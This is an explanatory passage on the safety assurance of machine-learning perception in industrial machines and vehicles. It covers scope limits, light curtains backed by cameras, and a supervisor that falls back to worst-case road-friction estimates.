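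Kläs and colleagues give credit for a limit that a simple sensor enforces. In the stop-sign example, half of the uses outside the intended scope occur because the car has left Germany, and a GPS check detects 99 per cent of those border crossings. The GPS check and the monitor that catches 30 per cent of errors together raise the miss rate allowed in testing to 2.5 in 1,000. This is above the target of 2 in 1,000 because the two measures make up the difference. Kläs and colleagues also recommend learned detectors of unusual inputs, but give them no such credit because measuring their performance would require a representative sample of everything outside the scope, which nobody can collect.

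A limit also excludes only the errors that somebody has found. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that many autonomous systems work in environments that no one can fully specify and that change over time. A factory hall is more predictable than a city street, but it also changed in the wet season. Developers who exclude a region after a test must also not count the rest of that test as clean. If all five misses in a trial involved grey overalls, excluding grey overalls necessarily leaves a record without misses, so the claim for the remaining conditions needs new entries.

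### Why keep the camera

If the curtain holds the SIL, an assessor gives the camera no credit for reducing risk. A common reason to pay for one anyway is availability. Suppose an emergency stop halts production for five minutes, because the machine has to be realigned, and a controlled stop halts it for 30 seconds. With two entries an hour, a factory that has only the curtain loses ten minutes of every hour. A camera that watches the approach can bring the machine to a controlled stop before the person reaches the curtain, which cuts the loss to one minute. When the network misses somebody, the curtain stops the machine and the factory loses five minutes. One miss in 10,000 entries is excellent for that job, and even the wet-season rate causes only one emergency stop every four days. In the terms of TR 5469, the camera has moved from usage level A1 to level C.

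Another reason to use a learned component is performance. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) considers a vehicle that follows another. The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, which depends on the grip of the road. Without a measurement, the follower must assume that the leader has the best possible grip and can stop abruptly. If both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second, and the follower has a reaction time of half a second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, the gap is 40 metres for a leader with a friction coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 0.5, roughly a wet road, it is 19 metres. A learned component that estimates the friction could therefore halve the gap on a wet road. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a supervisor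 replaces the estimate with the worst-case value and the follower drops back.

The fallback is conventional, but the gain still depends on safety claims. An estimate that is too low shortens the gap to 19 metres when 40 are necessary, so the developers have to show that the supervisor catches nearly all such errors. Groß and colleagues suggest tolerating more uncertainty at low speed, where a collision does less harm. They also cite a warning in ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that each one seems to need only a lower safety level.

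The camera may also detect somebody who crawls under the lowest beam, and an assessor can welcome that risk reduction without giving it numerical credit. Kläs and colleagues similarly argue that, for small risks that people have always accepted, a warning that often fails to appear may still be better than none. The danger is that a manager may later decide the curtain is superfluous, because in dry weather the log would show it stopping only about one person every seven months whom the camera had missed.
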